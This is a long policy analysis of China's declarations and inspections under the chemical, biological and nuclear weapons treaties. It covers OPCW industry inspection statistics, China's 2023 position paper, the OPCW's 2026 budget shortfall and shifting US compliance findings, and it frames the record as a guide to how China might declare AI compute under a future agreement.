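# China's declaration and inspection record under the chemical, nuclear and biological weapons regimes, and what it suggests about AI compute

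## What declarations and inspections are, and how a state's record is judged

Under several arms control treaties, states file declarations, which are formal statements to a treaty body or to the other members about factories, laboratories and materials that could serve a weapons programme. Some treaties add inspections, in which international staff visit the declared places and check them against the declarations. China has filed declarations on biological laboratories, nuclear facilities and chemical plants, in some cases since the 1980s, and has received inspectors at its chemical plants and at some of its nuclear facilities.

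No treaty yet obliges a state to declare its AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. An agreement to limit or monitor advanced AI would probably need such declarations, and few would matter more than China's. Before using China's decades of filings under the weapons regimes to forecast how it would declare compute, we need to know what a good record consists of and who can tell whether a state has one.

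### An invented factory

Suppose a company makes 450 tonnes a year of triethanolamine, an ingredient in detergents and cosmetics that can also be used to make a blister agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, sorts such substances into three schedules by their danger and their civil use. Triethanolamine is in Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts.

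The convention's text, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, requires a state to declare every site that made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical last year or is expected to next year. The form for the invented factory gives its owner, its address, the buildings concerned, the chemical and its purpose. It gives the amount only as a range, here "200 to 1,000 tonnes". The government must send in the figures within 90 days after the end of the year, and the forecast for the coming year at least 60 days before that year begins.

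Because the factory makes more than 200 tonnes, the OPCW's staff can also select it for inspection. They choose sites at random, with some weighting for geography and for what they know of each site. The government gets 120 hours' notice. The inspectors then have 24 hours at the plant, unless both sides agree to more, to look at storage areas, feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels and the handling of waste. They may take samples. They can see production records, or parts of the site away from the declared plant, only if the government agrees. They are there to check that the work matches the declaration and that nobody is secretly making a Schedule 1 chemical, the class that includes nerve agents.

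Inspectors learn from a state's declaration where to go and what they should find there. The chance of a visit gives the state a reason to describe its declared plants honestly. But the sites to be inspected are drawn only from those the state has declared, and the number of visits is capped. For Schedule 3 plants and certain other chemical plants together, a state receives at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year. A country with 340 reaches the cap, and in a country with 1,000, at least 980 will go uninspected under these rules in a given year.

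### Four tests of a record

A declaration is complete if it covers everything the state had to declare, correct if its contents are accurate, and timely if it arrives by the deadline. The fourth test is whether the state accepts inspectors, letting them in when it should and showing them what they have a right to see. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) uses much the same criteria, and lists the timeliness and completeness of reports and the ease of inspectors' access among the signs of how well a state cooperates.

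A state can pass some of these tests and fail others. Say the company owns a second factory elsewhere, also making 450 tonnes, and the government leaves it off the form. If the form arrives in March, its figures for the first factory are right, and the inspectors get a full tour, the record is punctual, accurate and open but omits half of the production. If the government instead lists both factories but puts one that made 5,000 tonnes in the 200-to-1,000 range, the declaration is complete but incorrect. (Had that factory made 900 tonnes while its owner claimed 450, the form would still be correct, since both figures fall in the same range.) A complete and correct form that arrives in June fails only the test of timeliness. If the government turns the inspectors away, outsiders may never learn whether the form was complete and correct.

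In practice, the serious problem has been states leaving things out of their declarations. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* (2024) records that Albania joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994 but acknowledged its 16 tonnes of mustard agent only in 2003. Syria declared a stockpile in 2013, and in January 2016 the OPCW announced that all 1,308 tonnes had been destroyed. Reports of chemical attacks continued, which raised the question of what Syria had left out. The inspectors had done their job on the declared stock, but that work could not show whether the declaration was complete.

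For years, the IAEA's nuclear inspectors began with a state's initial report and checked whether it was correct. In 1991, the agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995, according to a chronology by the US Department of Energy (2021), its board reaffirmed that safeguards in states without nuclear weapons should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. The agency does this partly by comparing a state's declarations with government documents, company publications, scientific papers and information from third parties, as the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes. According to an article in the agency's own bulletin, though, nobody can deal effectively with completeness unless the state cooperates closely.

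Outsiders can count filings, dates and visits, but they can rarely tell how much a state has left out. A summary based on these items will therefore tend to make any state's record look better than it is, and a forecast about compute should give them less weight than one might expect from their number. It would be just as wrong to treat a state's failure to prove its declarations complete as evidence of concealment, since almost no state could prove that.

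Timeliness is the least telling of the four. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention should submit their yearly reports by 15 April, but *How to submit* (2024), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says a late report is much better than none. A report may be late only because a ministry is overworked, although a delay of several years or a sudden halt in reporting is more telling.

Denying inspectors access counts against a state only where they had a right to it, because a treaty may allow a state to hold things back. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government shield equipment or documents unrelated to chemical weapons, provided it still demonstrates its compliance. Some governments reserve the right to withhold more. The Arms Control Association notes that US law lets the president refuse an inspection under the convention or stop samples from leaving the country.

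### What each treaty demands

A state's declarations can be legally binding, politically binding or voluntary. A state that fails to make a declaration required by a treaty is in breach of it. Politically binding declarations are ones that treaty members have agreed to make, but the agreement has no legal force. A state can stop making voluntary declarations without breaking any rule.

There are also different types of inspection. The visit to the invented factory was a routine inspection, a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events where teams verify declarations. It counts more than 5,500 OPCW inspections of all types in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

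A challenge inspection can check a site that a state has left off its declaration. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and inspectors may arrive at the border 12 hours after the government learns of the request. Only the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop the inspection. It must do so within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority, and the two states concerned cannot vote. Every member receives the final report, which includes the team's assessment of how much access it got. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 24 years. The threat of one may still deter violations, but the procedure has produced no evidence about whether any state's declarations, including China's, are complete.

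The Chemical Weapons Convention is thus the strictest of the regimes in this record, with binding declarations and both kinds of inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither binding declarations nor inspections. Its members exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), on laboratories, biodefence, outbreaks and past programmes. According to the article *BWC confidence building measures*, these reports are not a legal obligation, and the members who created them in 1986 called them "politically binding measures". This could change, because a working group of members has a mandate to examine measures on compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding ones (mandate reproduced by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, 2026).

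Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material to weapons, and a state's obligations depend on its status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five need not accept any, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists some or all of its civil facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. Although the offer is voluntary, the agreement binds the state for the facilities the IAEA selects. An Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and access, but for these five states it contains only the measures each has accepted.

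Completeness therefore has a narrower meaning for China's nuclear declarations. The IAEA defines undeclared material as material that a state was obliged to declare and did not, so China breaks no promise by leaving a reactor off its list. The agency's yearly conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states covers only nuclear material "in selected facilities", as Nuclear Engineering International reports. Neither the list nor the conclusion gives a forecaster any information about a site that China left off.

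China took on these duties over eighteen years. The dates below come from the IAEA's treaty register and from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025).

| Year | China's step | What it has to declare | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Joins the Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly reports, a political duty that began in 1987 | Nobody |
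| 1984 | Joins the IAEA | No facilities, by membership alone | Nobody, by membership alone |
| 1989 | Safeguards agreement enters into force | Civil facilities and material that China offers | IAEA, at the facilities it selects |
| 1992 | Joins the NPT | No facilities, as a nuclear-weapon state | Nobody |
| 1997 | Ratifies the Chemical Weapons Convention (signed 1993) | Chemical weapons, past weapons plants and relevant industry, as a binding duty | OPCW, by routine and challenge inspection |
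| 2002 | Additional Protocol enters into force (signed 1998) | Extra information that China agreed to give | IAEA, as far as China agreed |

### Who can judge the record

The treaty bodies have the best view of declared sites. OPCW inspectors check declarations against the plants in person, and if they have doubts that talks with the government do not resolve, the OPCW's staff must report them to the Executive Council. The public sees very little of this. A state can designate its own information as confidential, and without that state's consent the OPCW may publish little beyond general accounts of its work. Other member governments receive the declarations, but inspection reports mostly stay confidential.

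Silence from the OPCW is therefore mild evidence in a state's favour. It suggests that inspectors found no scandal at the sites they visited, though they may have settled some matters in private. The organisation has conflicting incentives, because its reputation depends on catching cheats while its daily work depends on the goodwill of the governments it inspects. Biological weapons have no inspectorate, and the UN office that collects the yearly reports cannot visit sites to check them.

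China knows more about its own facilities than any outsider does, but it also has the most obvious interest in being judged well. Its foreign ministry describes the country's chemical declarations as timely and cites more than 726 OPCW inspections by July 2025. The inspection figure is easier to trust because the OPCW keeps its own count and could contradict a false one, whereas "timely" is China's assessment of itself. A government's statements are most credible when they go against its own interests, as Albania's did when it admitted to having mustard agent.

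The US government is the most persistent outside judge. The State Department publishes a yearly report on how other countries keep their arms control commitments. *New Language in the 2019 report* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019) notes that the department does this with the concurrence of the intelligence agencies. Their intelligence gives Washington a view of places that China has not declared, which the treaty bodies mostly lack. But the published report leaves out most of the evidence for its conclusions, and it comes from China's chief rival. Beijing rejects Washington's role as a judge altogether. In April 2020, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of fabricating issues and of "posturing as a judge or referee", according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World's Deadliest Weapons*.

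In 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of the American reports, the United States certified that Russia was in non-compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but wrote of China only that it "cannot certify" compliance. The wording matters because the statement about Russia is an accusation, while the one about China amounts to an admission that Washington does not know, and the two would be easy to confuse in a table of good and bad states. The April edition of the report (US State Department, 2025) has a separate entry for China under the Biological Weapons Convention.

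Independent researchers work from published filings, satellite images, company records and scientific papers. They can show their evidence, which inspectors and intelligence agencies usually do not, and they are free to compare a government's claims with its rivals' allegations. However, their access is limited. Many states restrict who may read their biological reports, and *BWC confidence building measures* says that hardly anyone analyses the ones that are available. Researchers also have interests of their own, since some work for advocacy groups, some depend on government grants, and finding cheating attracts more readers than finding that the forms were in order. A conclusion is about as firm as this subject allows when an independent researcher and a government with opposite interests both reach it from different evidence.

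## Chemical industry declarations and routine inspections in China

China declares more chemical plants to the OPCW than any other country and has received the most inspections. In early 2023 it declared 1,450 plant sites for their work in 2022, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Of these, 1,390 were large enough to be open to inspection, about 28 per cent of all such sites in the world. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes on condition that they declare the plants and let inspectors in.

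### What each kind of plant reports

Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gases and a few of their immediate ingredients. A state may make them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and may hold no more than a tonne in all. There are 28 sites for this work worldwide. China's belong to a military institute and have little to do with industry.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them, and that industry traditionally used in modest amounts. A site must report if it made, processed or consumed more than a threshold amount in any of the past three years, or expects to do so in the next. The threshold is one tonne for most Schedule 2 chemicals, but 100 kilograms or, in one case, one kilogram for the most toxic. The site must also declare its main activities, its production capacity and how much of each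 chemical it handled. Inspectors may visit once a site passes ten times the reporting threshold.

For Schedule 3 chemicals such as triethanolamine, only production counts towards the thresholds, so a company that buys triethanolamine and mixes it into detergent does not have to declare its plant to the OPCW.

The largest class by far is what the OPCW calls "other chemical production facilities". These plants make organic chemicals that appear on none of the schedules, often with equipment that could also make more dangerous ones. The class covers sites that make more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common elements in chemical weapons. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. Sites in this class have to declare only their main activities, the approximate number of plants,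 a range for total production and codes for broad groups of products, without naming each chemical.

At the end of 2024, this class made up 4,617 of the world's 5,502 declarable sites, according to the OPCW's review of that year (OPCW, 2025). The proportion in China is about the same. *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, a yearly Chinese account of how the country carries out the convention, reports that China declared 1,425 industrial sites in March 2015: 38 Schedule 2 sites, 176 Schedule 3 sites and 1,211 others. The OPCW therefore receives only the least detailed form of declaration for about 85 per cent of the sites China declares.

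That total has hardly changed since. Eight years later it was 1,450, although the two figures may not count sites in the same way. Closures and mergers can offset new construction, so a flat total doesn't prove that plants are missing from China's list. To check whether the list is complete, someone would have to start by comparing it with company records and satellite images, but the list is not public.

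### From a factory in Jiangsu to The Hague

Suppose the invented factory with its 450 tonnes of triethanolamine is in Jiangsu, the coastal province where the OPCW made nine of its 28 industry inspections in China in 2016. In January the company adds up its production for the past year and enters the figures in an online system. Chinese companies have filed online since autumn 2015, when they submitted their forecasts for 2016.

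The entries then pass through the local authorities. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), describes implementing bodies in the provinces concerned and offices in cities and counties with a large chemical industry. The provinces send the data to Beijing, where an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles the convention from day to day. A joint meeting of 17 government departments sits above this office, decides policy and coordinates the reception of inspectors. The national declaration reaches The Hague in March, with the Jiangsu factory as one of some 1,400 entries. Hong Kong and Macao also file through the central government.

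Chinese regulations require a company to have a permit to build a plant for controlled chemicals and to make, import or export them. Ministry officials can therefore check a factory's form against its permit instead of relying entirely on the company's honesty. A company that makes a scheduled chemical without appearing in the declaration would have to evade both the permit system and the reporting requirement. Outsiders cannot see how often officials check forms against permits.

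Honest mistakes are harder to catch. For example, a county official without a chemistry degree is unlikely to notice that a clerk has picked the wrong product code for a dye ingredient. In 2015 the government assigned the China National Chemical Information Center to work out which codes companies should use.

In 2015 China filed its figures for the past year in March, as the convention requires, and its forecasts in September, more than a month early. Plants in the largest class file no forecasts. China's 2023 report counts 53 annual declarations since 1997, all on time, which is consistent with two filings a year. This is China's own account, but the OPCW records the date of everything it receives, so it would be unwise for China to make a false claim in a document addressed to the organisation's members.

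### How the OPCW picks a site

The OPCW's staff choose which Schedule 2 plants to inspect based on risk, which depends on how dangerous the chemical is, what the plant could do and what it does. They give 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They choose among Schedule 3 plants and the large class of other plants by weighted random draw. A site that handles both kinds of chemical and has been inspected for one counts as inspected for the other, so it is selected less often.

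The national ceiling of 20 random inspections a year matters more for China than for any other country, because a country at the ceiling can build more factories without receiving more visits. China was at the ceiling in 2016, when inspectors visited seven Schedule 3 plants and 13 others.

| Kind of plant | Inspectable sites worldwide, end of 2024 | Inspections worldwide, 2024 | Sites China declared, March 2015 | Inspections in China, 2016 |
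|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 (18%) | 38 | 8 (21%) |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 (3%) | 176 | 7 (4%) |
| Other plants | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 1,211 | 13 (1%) |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the years in the table differ and the Chinese column includes some sites too small for inspection, but the difference in the bottom row is still large. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need 69 years to visit each of China's 1,387 Schedule 3 and other plants once. By contrast, they would visit a Chinese Schedule 2 plant about every five years.

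### What inspectors see, and what they write down

At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors check that the amounts made and used match the declaration, that nobody has diverted the chemicals, and that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. They look at the same sort of equipment as in the triethanolamine factory, but have a stronger right to see the records. They may also take samples to test for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

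In practice, inspectors seldom take samples. Eleven industry inspections worldwide involved sampling and analysis in 2016, one of them at a Chinese Schedule 2 plant. The number fell to zero in 2021 and 2022 and had recovered only to six in 2024. Most inspections therefore rely on observation, interviews with staff and paperwork. A careful cheat could prepare for all of these, especially with five days' notice, but cleaning a reactor well enough to defeat chemical analysis is much harder.

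Before they leave, the inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the government's representatives, and within ten days they write a final report. They grade any problems by seriousness. If the company has used a wrong product code, they may recommend only that the next declaration contain further information. If a point remains open, they record an "issue requiring further attention", and the OPCW's staff raise it with the government afterwards. An "uncertainty" is more serious because it goes to the Executive Council if the government cannot resolve it.

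Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, none produced an uncertainty, 11 (about one in 18) left an issue requiring further attention, and 108 led to a recommendation for fuller declarations. Inspectors also made three trips to plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection, because the declarations contained errors. Small faults in declarations are therefore normal.

China says in its 2023 report that every inspection has confirmed its strict compliance. That may well be true, but the inspections could still have found a fair number of open issues and wrong entries. If Chinese plants were average, more than half the inspections there would have ended with a request for more information.

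### Counting China's inspections

China publishes running totals of the inspections it has received, but the totals don't always cover the same kinds of inspection. Some include visits to munitions that Japan left behind at the end of the Second World War.

| Up to | All inspections | Japanese weapons | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 467 | 107 | 360 (the remainder) |
| April 2023 | 621 | 146 | 475 |
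| End of 2024 | 701 | Not stated | 508 ("civilian" sites only) |
| March 2025 | 710 | Not stated | Not stated |

The figures for 2024 come from a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), by China's State Council Information Office. By its figures, 193 inspections had taken place outside civilian industrial sites, 47 more than the number of inspections of Japanese weapons by April 2023. Further inspections of these weapons probably don't account for the whole difference, because the OPCW counted only 13 in China in all of 2024, which would leave 34 for the last eight months of 2023. The white paper probably leaves the military institute's laboratories out of the civilian figure, whereas the earlier industry total included them.

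Press reports in 2022 gave another figure, 593 "industrial" inspections. This cannot be right, since China had received only 508 industrial inspections two years later. The figure probably counted inspections of every kind, since that total stood at 621 in April 2023.

China received an average of about 24 inspections a year from the convention's entry into force in April 1997 to the end of 2016, and 29 a year from 2017 to 2024. Nearly all of the increase lies outside industry. Inspections other than those of Japanese weapons averaged 18 a year both up to the end of 2016 and from then until April 2023. The white paper's civilian figure gives a later average of at least 18.5.

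These averages obscure a gap during the pandemic. By China's figures, 84 of its 475 industry inspections took place between the start of 2018 and April 2023, which leaves 391 for the years before, and therefore 31 for 2017 alone. China also states that it received 75 inspections from 2018 to 2022, including 15 in 2022, which leaves 60 for 2018 to 2021. If it received about 30 a year in 2018 and 2019, as it did in 2016 and 2017, then almost none took place in 2020 and 2021. Worldwide, the OPCW still carried out 82 industry inspections in 2020 and 80 in 2021.

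China's strict border controls are the obvious explanation for the long interruption in inspections, and many other countries were also hard to enter. In early 2022 Beijing agreed a temporary arrangement with the OPCW, under which inspectors visited 14 Schedule 2 plants and one Schedule 1 site that year. They visited none of the more than 1,300 other plants. The interruption shows that a state can suspend most inspections for a public reason that others are reluctant to dispute, though it is not a sign that China was hiding anything at its plants. The running totals of inspections don't show the interruption because they can only go up.

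China seems to make an effort to accommodate inspectors when they can enter the country. It reports that it has accepted inspections in two consecutive weeks and during public holidays, opened five temporary points of entry, and arranged long trips through several provinces so that one team could visit more than one site. Such combined trips save the OPCW money, and it has been trying to organise more of them. The OPCW has not publicly accused China of refusing an industry inspection.

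### China beside other countries

The natural countries to compare with China are the United States, India, Germany and Japan, which also have large chemical industries. But the OPCW's annual report gives only world totals for sites, inspections, late declarations and open issues. The OPCW does not publish the breakdown by country, so any ranking of China against these four on the quality of its declarations would be guesswork.

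China had roughly 28 per cent of the world's inspectable sites but received about 10 per cent of all industry inspections between 2017 and 2024. The ceiling on inspections per state accounts for much of the difference. At the end of 2024, 80 states had sites open to inspection. If China's number was still about 1,390, the other 79 had 47 each on average. A state with 47 Schedule 3 and other plants can receive up to five random inspections a year, or one for every nine sites, whereas China receives at most one for every 70 or so. The United States or India would reach the same ceiling if it had many hundreds of such sites. So although China receives more inspections than any other state, as its officials like to mention, the chance that inspectors will visit any given Chinese plant may still be unusually small.

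If China submits its declarations on time, as it claims, it is among the majority of states that do. In 2024, 26 of the 102 states that submitted declarations of past activities missed the deadline. The problem is persistent enough that the Executive Council's agenda for its March session has a separate item on timely submission (OPCW, 2026). The annual report does not name the states that were late.

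Some worldwide figures limit how many problems there can have been in China. The OPCW reports that states updated their entries for 99.5 per cent of the other chemical production facilities in 2024, which left only about 23 sites worldwide without an update. China has well over a thousand of these plants, so it must have updated almost all of them. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties anywhere that year, and therefore none in China, and no more than 11 Chinese inspections can have left an issue open. These figures are stronger evidence than China's own statements because they come from the inspectors' side, but they cover only one year and only the plants that China chose to list.

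Trade figures are the weakest part of the system. When one state exports a scheduled chemical to another, both report the quantity, so the OPCW can compare the two reports. In the declarations for 2023, 807 transfers between members were large enough to require both reports, and the reports did not match for 567 of them (70 per cent). The mismatches involved 89 states. The annual report does not give the number that involved China.

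### The 2023 position paper

At the convention's review conference in May 2023, the People's Republic of China (2023) submitted a position paper on how the OPCW should inspect industry. The paper is the best public evidence of what Chinese officials think is wrong with the system, and it covers both the accuracy of declarations and the number and distribution of inspections.

The paper lists the declaration entries that states most often get wrong, according to the OPCW's findings: a site's main activities, its capacity for making Schedule 2 chemicals, the product codes for organic chemicals, and the number of plants on the site that make them. China attributes many of these errors to different readings of the same instructions. For example, two engineers can disagree about a plant's capacity depending on whether they assume that it runs day and night. China proposes that the OPCW give clearer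 guidance on each of these points.

In 2018 Chinese officials compiled a catalogue of around 9,000 organic chemicals. It lists each chemical's names, registry number, formula, structure, main use and correct product code, and notes whether it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. China checked the catalogue with the OPCW's staff and released it in 2019 as a free download. A factory that once had to work out whether its product counted as a "discrete organic chemical" can now look it up. The catalogue was worth the effort for a country with over a thousand plants in this class, and other states can use it too.

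The paper also attributes the mismatches in trade figures to differences in how countries collect import and export data, rather than to neglect or deliberate falsehood, and cites several rounds of expert meetings that reached the same conclusion. For example, two countries can record the same shipment in different years if it leaves one port in December and arrives at the other in January. This explanation must be mostly right, because 70 per cent of the larger transfers fail to match and it is hard to believe that 89 states are all cheating. But so much innocent error would also make it easy for a state to hide a deliberate misreport, which is a good reason to adopt the common rules that China suggests.

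The proposals about inspections are more open to suspicion. One concerns a group of Schedule 2 chemicals with the code 2B04, in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to a small carbon group. Sarin contains the same kind of bond. Manufacturers have adopted these compounds as flame retardants because of health and environmental worries about older ones containing chlorine or bromine. According to the paper, 2B04 plants now account for 60 to 70 per cent of all declared Schedule 2 sites and have contributed to a backlog of inspections. China wants the OPCW to reassess the risk these plants pose and re-inspect them less often.

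China has a respectable technical case for asking for fewer repeat inspections, and it does not object to an initial inspection of each plant. The convention requires the OPCW to choose Schedule 2 plants according to risk. The paper points out that Schedule 2 was meant for chemicals with little commercial use and no longer fits a product that goes into textiles and building materials by the tonne. If most inspections go to makers of flame retardants, fewer remain for plants with more worrying chemicals. Other members also take the question seriously, and the OPCW's report for 2024 lists the method of assessing risk at Schedule 2 plants among that year's topics of consultation.

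But the change would also suit China. Unlike its random inspections, its Schedule 2 inspections have no national ceiling, so they can grow with its industry. They rose from eight in 2016 to 14 in 2022, although in 2022 inspectors visited almost no other sites in the country. The paper does not give the number of the world's 2B04 plants that are Chinese, so readers cannot tell from it how much China stands to gain.

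China's proposal for the largest class of plants reflects a similar interest. The OPCW gives priority to sites it has never inspected, but small countries are gradually running out of them. The number of states with any left is due to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years of the paper. After that "tipping point", more and more of the sites selected would be in the countries with the most plants. China suggests treating a site as uninspected again if its only inspection was long enough ago, which would put small countries back in the draw. It also wants an even geographical spread to be the main factor in the selection. With a fixed number of inspections, that would further reduce the share going to the countries with most of the plants. The convention does mention geography, however, and there is good reason not to concentrate all inspections in a few countries.

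The paper reads like the work of officials who know the system very well and want it to be more accurate and less trouble. Its proposals on declarations would take China some effort and improve everybody's data. None of its proposals on inspections would clearly bring more inspectors to China, though one could if Chinese plants have a record of open issues or large changes in output, because it would concentrate repeat visits on such sites. This kind of self-interest is common among states with large industries and is far from obstruction. The proposal on 2B04 plants deserves the most attention, because it would reduce visits to the Chinese plants that inspectors now see most often and whose chemistry is among the closest to that of nerve agents.

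### The shortage of money in 2026

How many inspections China receives also depends on whether the OPCW can pay for them. Before the pandemic, it carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It completed 200 in 2024 and another 200, in 39 countries, in 2025, and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). By the speech in March, inspectors had completed 45 of the 210 planned for 2026, which was on schedule, but the Director-General warned that the plan might be impossible to complete. He cited insecurity, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries, and urged members to pay overdue contributions. Late payments had forced the organisation to take €3 million from its reserves in 2025.

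The United States owed the most. In late September, *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) published a letter to the US Secretary of State in which a group of chemical weapons experts put the unpaid American dues for 2026 at $17 million, about a fifth of the organisation's budget. The experts also cited a July warning from the OPCW's financial advisers that the organisation might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections from mid-August. By mid-October the United States had paid about 20 per cent of its dues for the year, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (Prime, 2026), a Russian news agency's account of a Washington Post report.

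By November the OPCW was short of a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December so that the organisation could take stock. The order applied to every branch of staff from 1 December, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), and she also wanted to use the pause to review the plans for 2027.

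It is not yet clear whether the shortage has reduced the number of inspections in China. The experts who wrote in September thought the OPCW might already have begun to cut back, but did not know. A pause in all operations would stop any industry inspections due in December, but none of these accounts gives the number lost or the countries that would have received them. If China's total for 2026 is lower than usual, the most likely reason will be the unpaid American bill, and it would be a mistake to record the drop as a Chinese refusal.

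## China's declarations about its own military chemical work

Nearly all the sites China declares belong to civil industry, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires governments to account for their armed forces' chemical work. In 1997 China declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme and had since dismantled it. Each year it files declarations on two military laboratories and information on its defences against chemical attack. The United States has long disputed parts of this account, although its accusations have changed a good deal.

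### What governments must declare about military work

A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its military chemical work. According to the US State Department's *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2011), it must list any chemical weapons it holds and any factory that has made them since the start of 1946. It must also list its riot control agents, such as tear gas, and the laboratories and test sites that it built or used mainly to develop chemical weapons in that period. Members must declare past transfers of weapons too. The State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) accuses Iran of failing to declare weapons that it sent to Libya during the Libya–Chad war of 1978 to 1987. A state must destroy the weapons and weapons factories it declares, although it may convert a factory to peaceful use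 instead.

Armed forces also need small amounts of real agent, for example to test gas masks and detectors. The convention allows each state one small-scale facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals, with reaction vessels of up to 100 litres, and lets certain other laboratories make up to 10 kilograms a year. The government reports the output of the facility and these laboratories by the end of March, and their plans for the next year by early October. A separate article requires it to report each year on its national programme for protection against chemical weapons.

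The purpose of the work matters more than the limits on quantity. The State Department reads the convention as banning research to improve a chemical weapon even if nobody handles a toxic chemical, such as testing a new shell filled with a harmless substitute. Research on protecting soldiers is legal, even if it uses nerve agent. A government can therefore report every gram correctly and still be in breach, and inspectors who weigh the chemicals may not learn what the scientists intend to do with them.

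### The programme China declared in 1997

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports in its *China Chemical Overview* that China declared small-scale facilities for making chemical warfare agents, and that these have since been "verifiably destroyed". The profile does not give the number of facilities, though the plural implies at least two. Worldwide, 14 states declared 97 such facilities, and by the end of 2023 the OPCW had certified 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted. China must be one of the 14, but the OPCW's annual report does not break the total down by state.

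The certificates are good evidence about the plants that China named. The Arms Control Association goes further and writes that more than 500 inspections have verified the dismantling of the programme. But most inspections in China have been at ordinary chemical plants, where inspectors learn nothing about what the army made decades ago.

China is not among the eight states that declared a stockpile, so it in effect told the OPCW that it had once made chemical agents and had none left. American officials tried for years to find out what it had done with them.

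Sources give different years for China's initial declarations. NTI and the Arms Control Association both say 1997, and China reports that it filed its first declaration on abandoned Japanese weapons in May of that year. The State Department says 1998, which would make the initial declarations at least seven months late, but it does not accuse China of missing the deadline, so the 1998 date is probably a mistake or refers to additional material.

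### Two laboratories at a military institute

The Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences, runs both laboratories that China declares for Schedule 1 work. One is the country's single small-scale facility, and the other is known as the 10 kg laboratory, after its yearly production limit. According to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, China declared the laboratories' past output and its information on chemical defence in March 2015, and the laboratories' plans that September.

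The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) confirms, at least for the cycle it covers, China's own claim that it keeps to this timetable. China declared the laboratories' work for 2024 on 12 March 2025, 19 days before the deadline, and their plans for 2026 on 15 September 2025, 17 days early. Of the 24 states that filed such plans, only Britain and Slovakia filed sooner, and three were late. The same document shows that China submitted its industrial declarations on 21 March and 31 October 2025, the second one day before the deadline.

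The OPCW inspects Schedule 1 laboratories more closely than any other kind of site. In 2024 its inspectors visited 11 of the 28 worldwide. At that rate, each would be visited every two or three years. The inspections took an average of 21 inspector-days each, compared with eight for plants in the largest industrial class. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that, besides the Schedule 1 inspection in 2022, the OPCW made a technical visit to the institute's small-scale facility in June 2019.

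The institute also works for the OPCW. One of its laboratories has been approved since 1998 to analyse inspection samples, according to NTI. The OPCW's staff probably know this institute better than any other military site in China, but they learn little from it about military laboratories that China has not declared.

China first sent information on its chemical defence in 2002, five years after the convention took effect. The State Department confirmed in 2011 that China had sent it every year since. The slow start was not unusual. Denmark first filed in 1997 but has filed annually only since 2006.

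### How the American accusations changed

When the US Senate approved the convention, it required the president, under Condition 10(C), to report every year on which countries of interest to the intelligence agencies were complying. If the government can't certify a country, it has to explain why in a classified version and a public one. These documents and the State Department's broader compliance reports, which NTI quotes, contain most of the public case against China.

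| US report | Position on China |
|---|---|
| 2003 | China has an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile |
| 2005 | China could mobilise industry to make chemical weapons; it is unclear whether it does offensive research |
| 2010 | The United States cannot confirm that China has fully declared its past production, what it did with the agents, or a transfer to another country |
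| 2011 | China's declaration of its past programme is accurate; a question remains about a pharmaceutical factory |
| 2012 | China does not appear among the countries with compliance issues |
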